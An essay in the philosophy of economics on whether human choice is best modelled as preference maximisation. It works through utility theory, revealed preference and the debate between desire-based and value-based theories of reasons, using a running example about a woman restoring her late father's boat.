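# Reasons and Preferences: Whether Human Choice Is Best Modelled as Preference Maximisation

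## What preference maximisation says and what it leaves open

Preference maximisation is the usual model of choice in economics and decision theory. In this model, a person's preferences rank everything she might do, with ties allowed, and she does whatever ranks highest among the options open to her. Economists use the model to predict what people buy and how much they work, and many also treat it as a standard of rational choice. Critics argue that people often act for reasons they find in the people, objects and activities they care about, and that a ranking misses something about such reasons. The model assumes less than words like "utility" and "maximise" suggest, and judging this criticism requires knowing how much it does assume.

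Those words come from an older theory. Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people seek pleasure, which they called "utility". On their view, a person preferred one thing to another because it gave her more pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts the economist Vilfredo Pareto's objection that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should make do with comparisons of more and less preferred. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility became a way of representing preferences.

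### A ranking and its numbers

Maya can spend a free Saturday restoring her late father's boat, working a paid overtime shift, or resting. The notation $x \succeq y$ means that she prefers $x$ to $y$ or is indifferent between them. If $x \succeq y$ holds and $y \succeq x$ does not, she strictly prefers $x$; if both hold, she is indifferent. Her preference relation is the set of all these comparisons, and economists require it to be complete and transitive. *Completeness* means that for any two options $x$ and $y$, $x \succeq y$ or $y \succeq x$ or both, so she is never unable to rank them. *Transitivity* means that if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$, then $x \succeq z$.

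Suppose Maya puts the boat first, work second and rest last. We can turn this ranking into a utility function by giving each option a number equal to how many options she ranks no higher than it, including itself. The boat gets 3, work gets 2 and rest gets 1.

The same recipe works for any finite set of options. If $x \succeq y$, then by transitivity everything at or below $y$ is also at or below $x$, so $x$ has at least as high a count. If she strictly prefers $x$, its count is higher, because it includes $x$ itself and the count for $y$ does not. With completeness, that gives

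$$u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ exactly when } x \succeq y.$$

The converse also holds, because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. The course notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state both directions as one theorem: on a finite set, a utility function exists if and only if the preference relation is complete and transitive.

Infinite sets of options need a further condition, continuity. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, gives the example of Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but if both qualities can vary continuously, no assignment of numbers reproduces it.

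Only the order of the numbers matters, so Maya's 3, 2, 1 could just as well be 100, 7, −2. Calling her a utility maximiser means only that she ranks no available option above the one she picks, not that she is trying to obtain the 3. Nobody can tell from the numbers why she ranks the options as she does. They would be 3, 2, 1 whether she loved her father and the boat was his, means to sell it in the spring at a profit, promised her brother and resents every hour of it, or cannot stand the manager on the Saturday shift.

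The money pump is a well-known argument that preferences should be transitive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she would always pay some sum for the next trade, however many she has already made, and one can reject that assumption. Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of reason. Hausman sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank two alternatives, and suggests treating completeness as a limit on where the theory applies.

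Preference maximisation also leaves open what counts as an option. Whether someone prefers coffee to beer depends on the circumstances. Most people want coffee with their cereal at seven in the morning, but they may want beer after mowing the lawn on a hot day, so the description of an option has to include whatever matters to the person choosing. But a theorist who is free to describe options in any way can make any pattern of preference fit the axioms. If Jack prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, the theorist can remove the cycle by splitting $x$ into "$x$ when the alternative is $y$" and "$x$ when the alternative is $z$". Hausman accepts that the axioms then rule out nothing. He turns to a proposal by the philosopher John Broome, who would count two outcomes as different only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. That may well be the right solution, but it requires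 a view about what it is rational to care about, and the formal theory was supposed to work without one.

### When the outcome is uncertain

Maya may not know how her Saturday will turn out. Expected utility theory treats an action as a lottery over its possible outcomes. If action $a$ leads to outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected utility is

$$EU(a) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),$$

and a rational person picks an action for which this sum is highest.

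The numbers 3, 2, 1 will not do for this purpose, because the gaps between the numbers now matter as well as their order. Suppose the boatyard closes if it rains, in which case Maya rests at home, and the chance of a dry day is 0.55. To find usable numbers, we can set the utility of a day on the boat at 1 and that of resting at 0, then ask her what chance of a boat day, with rest as the alternative, she would find exactly as good as the certain shift. If she answers 0.6, work has utility 0.6. Setting out for the boatyard has expected utility 0.55, so she should take the shift. With 3, 2, 1, the expected utility of setting out would have been 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.1, more than the 2 for work, so she would have gone to the boatyard. The two sets of numbers lead to different choices even though they put the three options in the same order. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as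 on a temperature scale.

This richer scale needs stronger axioms. The most disputed is independence, which requires that if two lotteries differ in only one prize, a person prefers the lottery whose differing prize she prefers. Another axiom makes her indifferent between a gamble on gambles and a simple lottery with the same overall odds of each prize, so any enjoyment of the gambling itself cannot affect her preference. Continuity also becomes more demanding. Hausman's example is Arlo, who prefers 100 dollars to 10 and 10 dollars to slow fatal torture. Continuity implies that for some small enough risk of the torture, Arlo would find a gamble for the 100 dollars at least as good as 10 dollars for certain. He would not obviously be irrational to refuse that gamble.

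### From choices back to preferences

In the account so far, preferences come first and explain choices. Revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938, reverses this order. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, older models derive choice from preference, while Samuelson's approach treats choice as basic and a preference ordering as only a formal summary of it. Samuelson wanted economics to avoid relying on unobservable mental states.

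In place of axioms about preferences he had a consistency condition on choices, the weak axiom of revealed preference. In words: if a person picks $x$ when she could have picked $y$, then she never picks $y$ without also being willing to pick $x$ from any set that contains both. Maya breaks it if she picks only the boat from the full list and then, once resting is off the list, picks only the overtime. (Economists speak of menu dependence when the ranking of two options changes with what else is on offer.)

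Choices that obey the axiom produce a ranking. Suppose an observer knows what Maya would pick from every pair of options and from all three together. Let $x\,R\,y$ mean that she picks $x$ from some set that contains $y$. She picks something from every pair, so $R$ is complete. Now suppose $x\,R\,y$ and $y\,R\,z$. If $z$ is among her picks from all three, the axiom requires $y$ to be among them too, and if $y$ is among them, it requires $x$. She picks at least one of the three, so $x$ is always among her picks. Therefore $x\,R\,z$, which makes $R$ transitive, and Maya chooses as if she were maximising $R$.

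Whether $R$ should be called a "preference" is a separate question, and Hausman argues that it should not. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. He could in fact have eloped with her, so the definition implies that he prefers death to eloping, when he is only mistaken about what he can choose. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as whether a hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. Hausman takes a preference to be a mental state, a comparison that covers everything the person considers relevant. On his view, choices are evidence of preferences only if we already know or assume what the chooser believes.

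### Choice, motive and welfare

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised a further shift in what economists mean by "preference". In his account, someone sees you choose $x$ and reject $y$, and declares that you have revealed a preference for $x$. Here "preference" is a label for your choice. But in ordinary speech a preference is an attitude behind the choice, so the label comes to stand for your motive. The economist then assigns a higher utility to what you "preferred" and takes utility to measure your interests, so the word now stands for your welfare.

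Maya's case shows how much a person's choice, motive and welfare can differ. She chooses the boat because of her promise to her brother, and by evening she is sore, has lost a day's pay and is no happier.

Under what Sen calls "definitional egoism", anyone who chooses consistently counts as maximising her own utility, whether she is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". He thinks this approach assumes too little, because we can learn what people prefer and how well their lives go in ways other than watching their choices. He thinks it also assumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare is only one of them. A defender can reply that "utility" is a technical term that economists may define as they like, which works as long as they do not then treat higher utility as evidence that someone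 is better off.

In *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2001) distinguishes the word's uses slightly differently. She writes that it does "triple duty", as the basis of economists' theories of behaviour, welfare and rationality. Including rationality matters because it turns the ranking into a standard, by which the rational act is the one that best satisfies the person's preferences, whatever they are.

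### Reasons, desires and self-interest

Many critics of the model prefer to talk about reasons, but "reason" is also ambiguous. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, while a motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That would be her motivating reason, but it does not count in favour of the tax as public policy.

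Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, points out that a person can have either kind of reason without the other. Someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief has a motivating reason but no normative reason to jump. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, he has a normative reason to stay out that does not affect what he does.

Desire and self-interest also need separating. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguishes three kinds of theory about what is in a person's interests. On the first, it is whatever would make her life happiest. On the second, it is whatever would best fulfil her desires throughout her life. On the third, certain things are good or bad for her whether or not she wants them. Even on the desire theory, getting what she wants now may not serve her interests, since it may frustrate much else she will want over her life.

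The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler made famous an older argument for the same separation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone gets welfare from playing hockey, but she would get none unless she wanted to play it for its own sake. Her own welfare therefore cannot be the only thing she wants. An egoist can accept that people have such desires and still dispute whether they refute egoism. But the argument shows that wanting a thing differs from wanting one's own good.

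### Four claims that are easy to run together

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to pull apart four claims that often travel under the one heading of preference maximisation:

1. People are self-interested: each person acts, in the end, for her own good.
2. All reasons come from desires: a fact favours an action only because the action would get the person something she wants.
3. All choice can be represented as maximising a ranking.
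4. Values can be read off behaviour: an observer who sees what someone chooses can tell what she values.

Economists have sometimes asserted that people are self-interested. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth made it the starting point of economics that self-interest alone moves people, although, as Sen notes, he thought the people of his century were mostly "impure" egoists. Yet someone who rejects Edgeworth's principle can still accept that all choice maximises a ranking. Suppose Maya restores the boat purely for her father's sake. He is dead and cannot thank her, she loses the pay, and for her own comfort she would rather be in bed. Her ranking is still boat, work, rest. It is complete and transitive, a utility function can assign its options 3, 2 and 1, and she picks the option with the highest number.

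Self-interest does not guarantee that a ranking exists either. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a pain device in his body that has settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he is offered $10,000 to turn it up one step, and he can never turn it down. He hardly minds the difference any single step makes, so he prefers each setting, with its money, to the one before. By the end he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. His preferences therefore form a cycle, which no utility function can represent, even if he cares only about his own comfort and money.

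The claim about desires is independent too. A person's ranking can result from her judgements about what is worth doing, in which case her reasons come before her preferences. In Hausman's example, Margaret prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee ice cream purely as a matter of taste, until a newspaper report links strawberry ice cream to an outbreak of E. coli. Her preference changes because she has learned a fact that bears on it. Her desire not to be ill could explain the change, or the badness of illness could, and the axioms are compatible with either explanation.

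An observer who sees only Maya's Saturday choice can't infer her values from it, because all four versions of her make the same choice for different reasons. Seeing a wider range of her choices would help. The Maya who wants a profit will accept a good offer for the boat, while the one who loved her father may not. Even then, the observer needs to know what she believes about the offer and the buyer.

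It is hard to settle whether the claim that all choice maximises a ranking could turn out false. If the options are fixed in advance, a person could show it to be false by violating the weak axiom. But people make choices at different times, so an apparent inconsistency may only mean that a person's tastes have changed or that she likes variety. Sen guessed in 1977 that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but so far unfalsified, and some who thought it "patently false".

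## The case for modelling all choice as preference maximisation

Defenders of the model can start by pointing out that it puts few limits on what people can want. As Maya's devotion to her father showed, a preference ranking need not be selfish, and it can include things that will never affect the person who holds it. In one of Hausman's examples, Abigail wants the Republicans to win back the Senate, although she knows that the result will not affect her own interests. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger or consistently seeks out pain can also be a preference maximiser.

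Game theorists depend on this breadth. Suppose two people must each decide, without conferring, whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets \$3. If neither does, each gets \$1. If only one does, she gets nothing and the other gets \$4. A player who cares only about her own money does better by refusing, whatever the other does. If both players are like that, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet many people cooperate when real money is at stake. Suppose one of them values a dollar for the other player as much as a dollar for herself. Her payoffs are then 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is better for her whatever the other does. Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, points out that several leading game theorists want payoffs to include everything that affects the players' preferences. On their view, this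 player is not in a prisoner's dilemma, although the sums of money are the same.

Economists also predict a good deal from few assumptions. Samuelson designed his weak axiom for shopping, where it has definite consequences. Suppose bread costs \$2 a loaf and cheese \$4 a pound, and Maya spends \$20 on 6 loaves and 2 pounds of cheese. She could have spent the same \$20 on 2 loaves and 4 pounds of cheese. The axiom implies that if she ever buys that second basket, she can't afford the first one that week. If bread rises to \$4, cheese falls to \$2, and she has only \$16, she can buy the second basket without breaking the axiom, because the first would cost \$28. But if bread falls to \$1 and cheese stays at \$4, the second basket costs \$18 and the first only \$14, so buying the second breaks the axiom. Economists can run this test using only prices and purchases, without knowing why she likes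 cheese.

Later economists extended this approach. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, credits Hendrik Houthakker with a stronger axiom, published in 1950, that has all the consequences for consumer demand that a utility function has. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now routinely fit such a function to observed choices and use it to predict what people will choose from new sets of options.

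The model also spares economists from having to judge people's ends. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that why people value what they do is "a question for psychologists or perhaps even physiologists". In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a review of Hausman's book on preference, Decancq considers what policymakers might use instead of preferences. One option is a fixed list of what makes a life go well, such as the ten items the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed. Decancq sees a danger of paternalism here, because somebody would have to decide how much each item counts for people who disagree about what a good life is.

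Hausman defends the use of preferences in policy on the grounds that when people are well informed and choosing for their own benefit, their preferences are good evidence of what benefits them. He does not claim that people are better off whenever they get what they prefer. You may want a sick stranger to recover, for example, but his recovery need not make your own life better. Economists can use preferences as evidence to compare policies without settling what welfare is, but they still have to judge for themselves whether people are well informed and self-interested in the case at hand.

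All of this is common ground among defenders of the model. They divide over what a preference is.

### Preference as a pattern of choice

On the behavioural version, saying that Maya prefers the boat to overtime means only that she does, or would, choose the boat when she could have either. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this version in 2008, writing that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous in the standard approach. Hausman (2011) quotes this remark in *Revealed-Preference Theory* in order to reject it. The game theorist Ken Binmore uses the term "Causal Utility Fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that someone picks $b$ over $a$ because $b$ has more utility for her. In his view, we give $b$ the larger number because she picks it.

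Many economists use "revealed preference" to mean only that behaviour is the evidence for preferences. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, distinguishes this from the stronger claim that preferences *are* behaviour. Hausman could accept the weaker claim, with the proviso that economists also need to know what people believe. Only the stronger claim conflicts with his view, and historians disagree about whether Samuelson himself ever held it.

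*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma, 2021) gives the best argument for defining preference by patterns of choice, now that few psychologists or philosophers object to talk of mental states. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long calculation, and psychologists disagree about how all this works. If the resulting choices are consistent, an economist can describe and predict them without taking sides. Researchers have applied the same mathematics to rats and pigeons, whose psychology is presumably quite unlike ours. A theory that defined preference as a particular kind of thought would exclude some of these cases, or at least have to justify including each one.

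Preferences defined in terms of choices seem unable to explain those choices. If "Maya prefers the boat" means that she chooses the boat, then her preference cannot be what made her choose it. Ian Little, an early supporter of revealed preference, replied in 1949 that a map of England explains the terrain of England, even though the mapmaker had only the terrain to work from. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2020) develops a similar idea, that we explain a choice by fitting it into a wider pattern. A map helps a walker predict what is over the next hill, but it is harder to see how it explains why the hill is there.

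Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that behavioural preferences can also explain causally. Her example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two kinds of agents, "dogs" and "cats", live on a grid. An agent with a threshold of 0.4 stays where she is if at least 40% of her neighbours are of her own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty cell that meets her threshold. When the two groups are about the same size and everyone has the same threshold, a threshold below one third leaves the grid mixed, while a higher one produces segregation. Changing the agents' disposition to move therefore changes the pattern of housing, and Vredenburgh takes causal explanation to consist in this kind of dependence.

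The model does explain how a segregated neighbourhood can result from fairly mild individual preferences. But it would give the same result whether the dogs dislike cats or just enjoy having other dogs nearby. Beck objects, more generally, that such explanations work only if a preference underlies the choices. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea and, in line with the independence axiom, also prefers a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. If preferences were just choices, the first choice would have to cause the second. But if someone grabs her hand and moves it to the tea, she will still pick the coin toss for coffee, because whatever makes her like coffee has not changed. A defender can answer that a preference is a standing disposition to choose, so grabbing her hand once does not alter it. Vredenburgh herself understands preferences this way. But Beck would then ask how this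 differs from saying that preferences are inner states that we identify by what they do.

### Preference as a total evaluation

Hausman instead defines a preference as a mental state, which he calls a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is an evaluation because it ranks things and moves the person to act, comparative because it always sets one option against another, and subjective because it concerns the options as the person understands them.

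For Hausman, a preference is a total evaluation, so Maya's promise to her brother helps determine what she prefers. In ordinary speech, she might say that she would prefer to stay in bed but has promised her brother, as though the promise competed with her preference. Hausman is partly replying to Sen, who thinks people sometimes act against their preferences out of commitment. *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism* (Hausman, 2011) argues from economists' assumption that beliefs, preferences and constraints together determine choice. If they do, anything else that influences the choice, including a promise, must do so by influencing the preference. A total evaluation need not be a careful one, though. It can rest on a whim, and it might not survive a minute's thought.

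Hausman's main argument against the behavioural version is the case of Romeo, who poisons himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, when he could have eloped with her. He prefers death to life without her, which he wrongly believes is his only alternative, but he does not prefer death to life with her.

The same thing happens in everyday choices. Guala imagines two diners at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather be at Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed. They make the same choice with opposite preferences. An observer who knows Tony's beliefs can work out his preference, and one who knows his preference can work out something about his beliefs, but no one can infer either from his choice alone. Mistaken beliefs also lead observers to make wrong predictions. In a case that Beck takes from Thoma's work, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream.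 An observer who concludes that she likes neat wasabi will be wrong about what she does next.

Hausman adds that people need preferences about outcomes they can never choose. Suppose my first move in a game decides which outcomes you can pick from. To move sensibly, I have to care which of them you will pick, although I never choose between them. Similarly, no single voter chooses who wins an election. Her past votes help to predict her next one only because they are evidence of which policies and kinds of politician she wants.

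### Describing the options as the chooser sees them

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but denies that this refutes the behavioural version. She proposes building beliefs into the description of the options. Romeo then chooses between death and life without Juliet, and his choice gives the right preference. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to agree with what the chooser believes about the options, so long as those beliefs are consistent with one another. It must also include any feature the chooser perceives that affects her choice, in the sense that she would sometimes choose differently if she thought the feature was absent. Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism", since it includes what people believe but not what they want.

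Hausman finds the result awkward. Vincent's choice now counts as eating at Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio, and Tony's as eating there when he could not. Their choices therefore differ even if they order the same pizza and nobody watching could tell the difference. This would trouble an economist who wanted to stick to observable facts, but it need not trouble Thoma, who supports the behavioural version on the grounds that economists can do without a theory of motives.

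A harder problem for her is that most preferences concern choices nobody has yet made. Hausman has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, so if he prefers the toast, that must be a fact about what he *would* choose. But anyone who says he would take the toast if he believed both were on offer is crediting him now with a disposition that depends on a belief, which in his view is the same thing as a mental preference.

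Beck attacks her second condition by asking why a description should include exactly those features that would change the choice. The obvious answer is that the person cares about these features, but this reintroduces the person's motives under another name. A behaviourist could reply that she can find out which features matter by varying them and observing the choices, without learning why they matter. That seems right, and it preserves a real difference from psychology. But it also brings the behaviourist close to Hausman, who does not ask economists to say why features matter before they predict a choice either.

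### Coffee, tea and complete states of the world

In the 2021 paper, Thoma criticises the opposing view with an example. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both in the kitchen each time. Her flatmate can easily explain this. She likes the taste of coffee better, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. If he tries to model her choices with a preference ranking, he can't use "coffee" and "tea" as the options, because she picks each over the other. Nor is she indifferent, since on either day she would have gone to some trouble to find the drink she wanted. He has to rank something like "coffee on a day with no meeting" and "tea before a meeting". To cover other mornings, he must add how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running low, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is present.

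She doubts that people have attitudes to options as detailed as these. The flatmate's explanation mentions only a liking for the taste of coffee and a wish to stay calm. Those attitudes are simple and partial, and they can produce a choice without first producing a ranking of elaborate combinations. On a quiet morning, the flatmate can choose coffee just for the taste, without thinking about meetings. So if the preferences in the model were mental states, they would often be states that nobody is in. She concludes that it is safer to treat them as a summary of choices and look for the mental causes of those choices afterwards.

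Hausman agrees that the axioms, taken strictly, require rankings of complete states of the world, and that no human being has such a ranking. He treats the axioms as an idealisation that works well enough when the options are few and the circumstances do not vary much. The flatmate can add the meeting to his model and ignore the rest. Hausman also points out that Thoma's *choices* are no more detailed than her attitudes. She only drank coffee one day and tea the next. An observer who has watched her for months will still be surprised when she takes tea on a quiet morning because of a sore throat.

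Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, accepts that simple descriptions are often good enough, but argues that the level of detail at which someone's choices become consistent may not be the level at which their attitudes explain anything. A modeller who insists that preferences are mental states may then have to choose between fitting the person's behaviour and describing their mind.

Beck thinks this problem can be avoided. Many philosophers identify a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of and whether or not the person is aware of it. A preference could then be the whole mechanism that leads Thoma to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, including the parts that are inactive on a given morning. Suppose an economist has only seen her on quiet days and always assigns coffee the higher utility. This fits every choice he has recorded, but it is false as a claim about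 the mechanism that produces her choices, as he will see when she chooses tea before her next important meeting.

Thoma seems to be right about the psychology. Few people rank anything as elaborate as the options in these models, and Hausman never says that they do. Whether the mechanism Beck describes should be called a "preference" seems to depend on what the word is useful for.

### Does economics need a definition?

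Angner (2018) argues in *What Preferences Really Are* that economists do not need a definition of preference. The economists who built the postwar theory deliberately left the term undefined. He sees little in the theory's structure, or in how economists use it, to suggest that people form preferences by adding up smaller evaluations, and he says cognitive scientists have found that people do not form preferences this way. He credits Hausman with something more modest, a useful model of the theory.

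Hausman replies that Angner has misread him, although he admits that some of his own wording invited the misreading. A *total* ranking leaves out nothing the person treats as relevant, but she need not have worked it out step by step, and economists need no theory of how she might have done so. Hausman thinks the postwar economists misdescribed what they were doing. On this account, little separates him from Angner on how people actually choose. The remaining question is whether it helps to define "preference". The Romeo case suggests that it does, since economists who equate preference with choice will misread what Romeo wanted.

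Guala offers a third account, in which preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different underlying causes, much as physicists speak of force whether its source is gravity or electromagnetism. For example, suppose the three members of a committee rank three plans in the orders $ABC$, $BCA$ and $CAB$. Two of the three prefer $A$ to $B$, two prefer $B$ to $C$, and two prefer $C$ to $A$, so the committee's preferences form a cycle although no member's do. This cycle comes from the voting, so a psychologist studying how one person evaluates options would not find its cause. Hausman calls the argument compelling and now limits his account to human beings.

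### What each version leaves to be explained

The behavioural version does not cover reasons, since Maya's ranking is the same whatever her motive. On Thoma's account, an economist first finds the pattern in someone's choices and then asks which mental states best explain it. Thoma expects these to be mostly partial evaluations of particular features, such as the taste of the coffee. So the behavioural version is compatible with everything the critics say about acting for reasons, but only because it leaves reasons out.

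On Hausman's version, reasons come in before the preference does. Maya weighs the promise, the pay and her tiredness, and her preference for the boat is the result. To say more than that people choose what they most prefer, an economist therefore needs an account of how preferences form. Hausman distinguishes a person's *final* preferences, which rank the alternatives she is choosing among, from *distal* preferences over the properties and consequences of those alternatives. Several familiar theories derive the final preferences from the distal ones. Expected utility theory does it with probabilities. Multi-attribute utility theory does it by scoring each option on several properties, and in its simplest form it adds up the weighted scores:

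$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,v_i(x).$$

Here $v_i(x)$ is how well option $x$ does on property $i$, and $w_i$ is how much that property counts. Suppose Maya gives loyalty to her family a weight of 0.5, money 0.3 and comfort 0.2. The boat scores 1, 0 and 0.2 on these, overtime 0, 1 and 0.1, and rest 0, 0 and 1. The totals are 0.54 for the boat, 0.32 for overtime and 0.2 for rest, which puts her options in the right order. The calculation also explains the order up to a point, since loyalty contributes 0.5 of the boat's 0.54.

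This does not explain why loyalty gets 0.5. Decancq suspects that the problem has only moved back a step, since we can also ask where the distal preferences come from. Hausman does not expect anyone to produce a complete theory of this, though he thinks economists could say much more than they do. He also says that the standard model is a poor guide to how people deliberate. If Maya's brother asks her why she is working on the boat, "because I prefer to" is true on Hausman's account but tells him almost nothing. It would be more useful to mention the promise or their father, which were reasons she had before she formed the preference.

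## Whether wanting something is by itself a reason to pursue it

Maya might say she is working on the boat because she promised to, or because it belonged to her father. Philosophers disagree about what makes such facts reasons. On *desire-based* theories, these facts are reasons for her to do the work only because of something she wants, perhaps to keep her word or to finish what her father began. On *value-based* theories, they are reasons because they make the work worth doing, and her wanting to do it is a response to that.

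Parfit (2001) points out in *Rationality and Reasons* that desire-based and value-based theories usually agree that people have some reason to do what they want, because most of what they want is worth having. The theories disagree about where the reason comes from, and so about its strength. Most desire-based theorists measure its strength by how much someone wants the thing, while value-based theorists measure it by how good it would be to get it. Parfit also notes that economists often define rationality in terms of desire. If desires give no reasons, someone could do what she most prefers and have no reason to do it.

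### Reasons that start from what a person wants

Desire-based theories owe much to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that reason is "the slave of the passions". On this view, reasoning can show someone how to get what she wants, but it can't give her an aim unconnected to her existing concerns. Scholars dispute whether Hume held the theory of reasons now named after him. In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that we explain an action by citing a desire and a belief that together caused it. For example, a woman puts the kettle on because she wants tea and believes that tea requires boiling water. Davidson thought this pair also "rationalises" what she did, by showing what she saw in it. He was explaining past actions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers concluded from his work that the reasons that justify actions must be closely connected to the reasons that explain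 them.

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) begins with the simplest desire-based theory, on which you have a reason to do something if and only if it would serve one of your desires. He rejects it because of cases like that of a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. The man's desire and belief would explain why he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, but he has no reason to drink it. Williams therefore asks what a person would come to want if she corrected her false beliefs, used her imagination and deliberated well. She has to start from her existing "motivational set", but Williams lets this include loyalties, patterns of emotion and unselfish projects.

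Williams's test case is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thinks Owen has no reason to enlist if no amount of good deliberation would lead him to it from his present motives. He argues that a reason must be something a person could act on, so it must be able to explain an action, and family tradition can't explain what Owen does while he cares nothing for it. An opponent can reply that a reason explains why an action is worth doing, even if nobody is moved to do it. Much of the later debate is about whether a reason has to explain why someone acts or why the action is worth doing.

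Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, illustrates the obvious appeal of the desire-based view with two party guests. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. The fact that there will be dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away, and the difference plainly has to do with what they want. Their desires also explain why each feels inclined to go or stay away when he hears about the dancing. If desires explain these reasons so well, it is natural to hope that they explain every reason.

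In Schroeder's own version, the desire is a background condition rather than part of the reason. Ronnie's reason is that there will be dancing, and this is a reason for him only because he loves to dance. This helps Schroeder with an old objection, that some reasons, such as the reason not to torture children, seem to hold for everyone. Several desires can support the same reason. Susan wants both coffee and philosophical conversation, and philosophers gather where the coffee is. She would therefore still have a reason to go to the lounge if she lost one of these desires. If *every* possible desire supported some reason in this way, everyone would have that reason whatever they wanted.

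This works only if an action can serve a desire by making its fulfilment just slightly more likely. Schroeder argues that we should accept this anyway. Suppose you want to be home by six, and only one of two equally pretty roads gives you any chance of it, a chance of one per cent. Your wish gives you some reason to take that road. It is much less clear that keeping a promise to someone powerless to retaliate helps with every possible desire, even by one per cent.

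### The radio and the saucer of mud

Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off, though he does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Elizabeth Anscombe had earlier imagined someone who wants a saucer of mud. If he says he just wants it, for no purpose, we do not yet understand him. It might help if he said that mud is a symbol of something, or that there is something delightful about it. Anscombe's view, which *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes, is that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He can be wrong that the mud has the good feature he sees in it, but the feature must be a real kind of good.

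Anscombe was asking when we can make sense of a want, and Quinn was asking when a want justifies anything. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The man is in a state that makes him turn on radios when he believes they are off.
2. This state and his belief explain why he turns on the radio in front of him.
3. He sees nothing good in having the radio on or in turning it on, and it is not a means to anything else he wants.
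4. A normative reason must count in favour of an action, at least a little.
5. The mere fact that something makes him act in a certain way does not count in favour of acting in that way.
6. So the urge explains the behaviour but does not justify it.
7. If a desire is just a state that moves people to act in the light of their beliefs, the urge is a desire. So some desires give no reason, and where a desire does seem to give one, something else must be responsible.

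Quinn supports the fifth step mainly by intuition, saying of the urge that "it does not make the act sensible". Smithies and Weiss argue for the step in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. The man does not act mechanically, since he will enter a room to get at its radios but not if he thinks they are wired to explosives. But if he asks himself why he bothers, he finds that he doesn't enjoy it and nobody benefits. He can't find the urge by introspection, because it has no feeling attached, so he has to infer it from his behaviour. He could only conclude that he has no reason to go on. Smithies and Weiss hold that a person has a reason only if she could reasonably believe, on reflection, that she has it. That principle is open to dispute, but they apply it only to what is rational from a person's own point of view, where it is more plausible than it would be for facts she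 has never heard of.

Quinn's case shows at most that someone can have a motive without a reason. That is compatible with Williams's view that nobody has a reason without a suitable motive, so the argument does not refute every desire-based theory. But it does weaken the hope that desires explain all reasons, because we now need to know why some desires give reasons and others don't.

### Looking at the thing wanted

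Value-based theorists answer that there is something good about dancing and nothing good about a radio playing to nobody. The philosopher Joseph Raz divides wants into urges, which afflict a person as an itch does, and desires proper, which last only while she believes there is something good about what she wants. An urge gives no reason. A desire proper already depends on a belief about reasons, so adding it to the list of reasons would count the same consideration twice.

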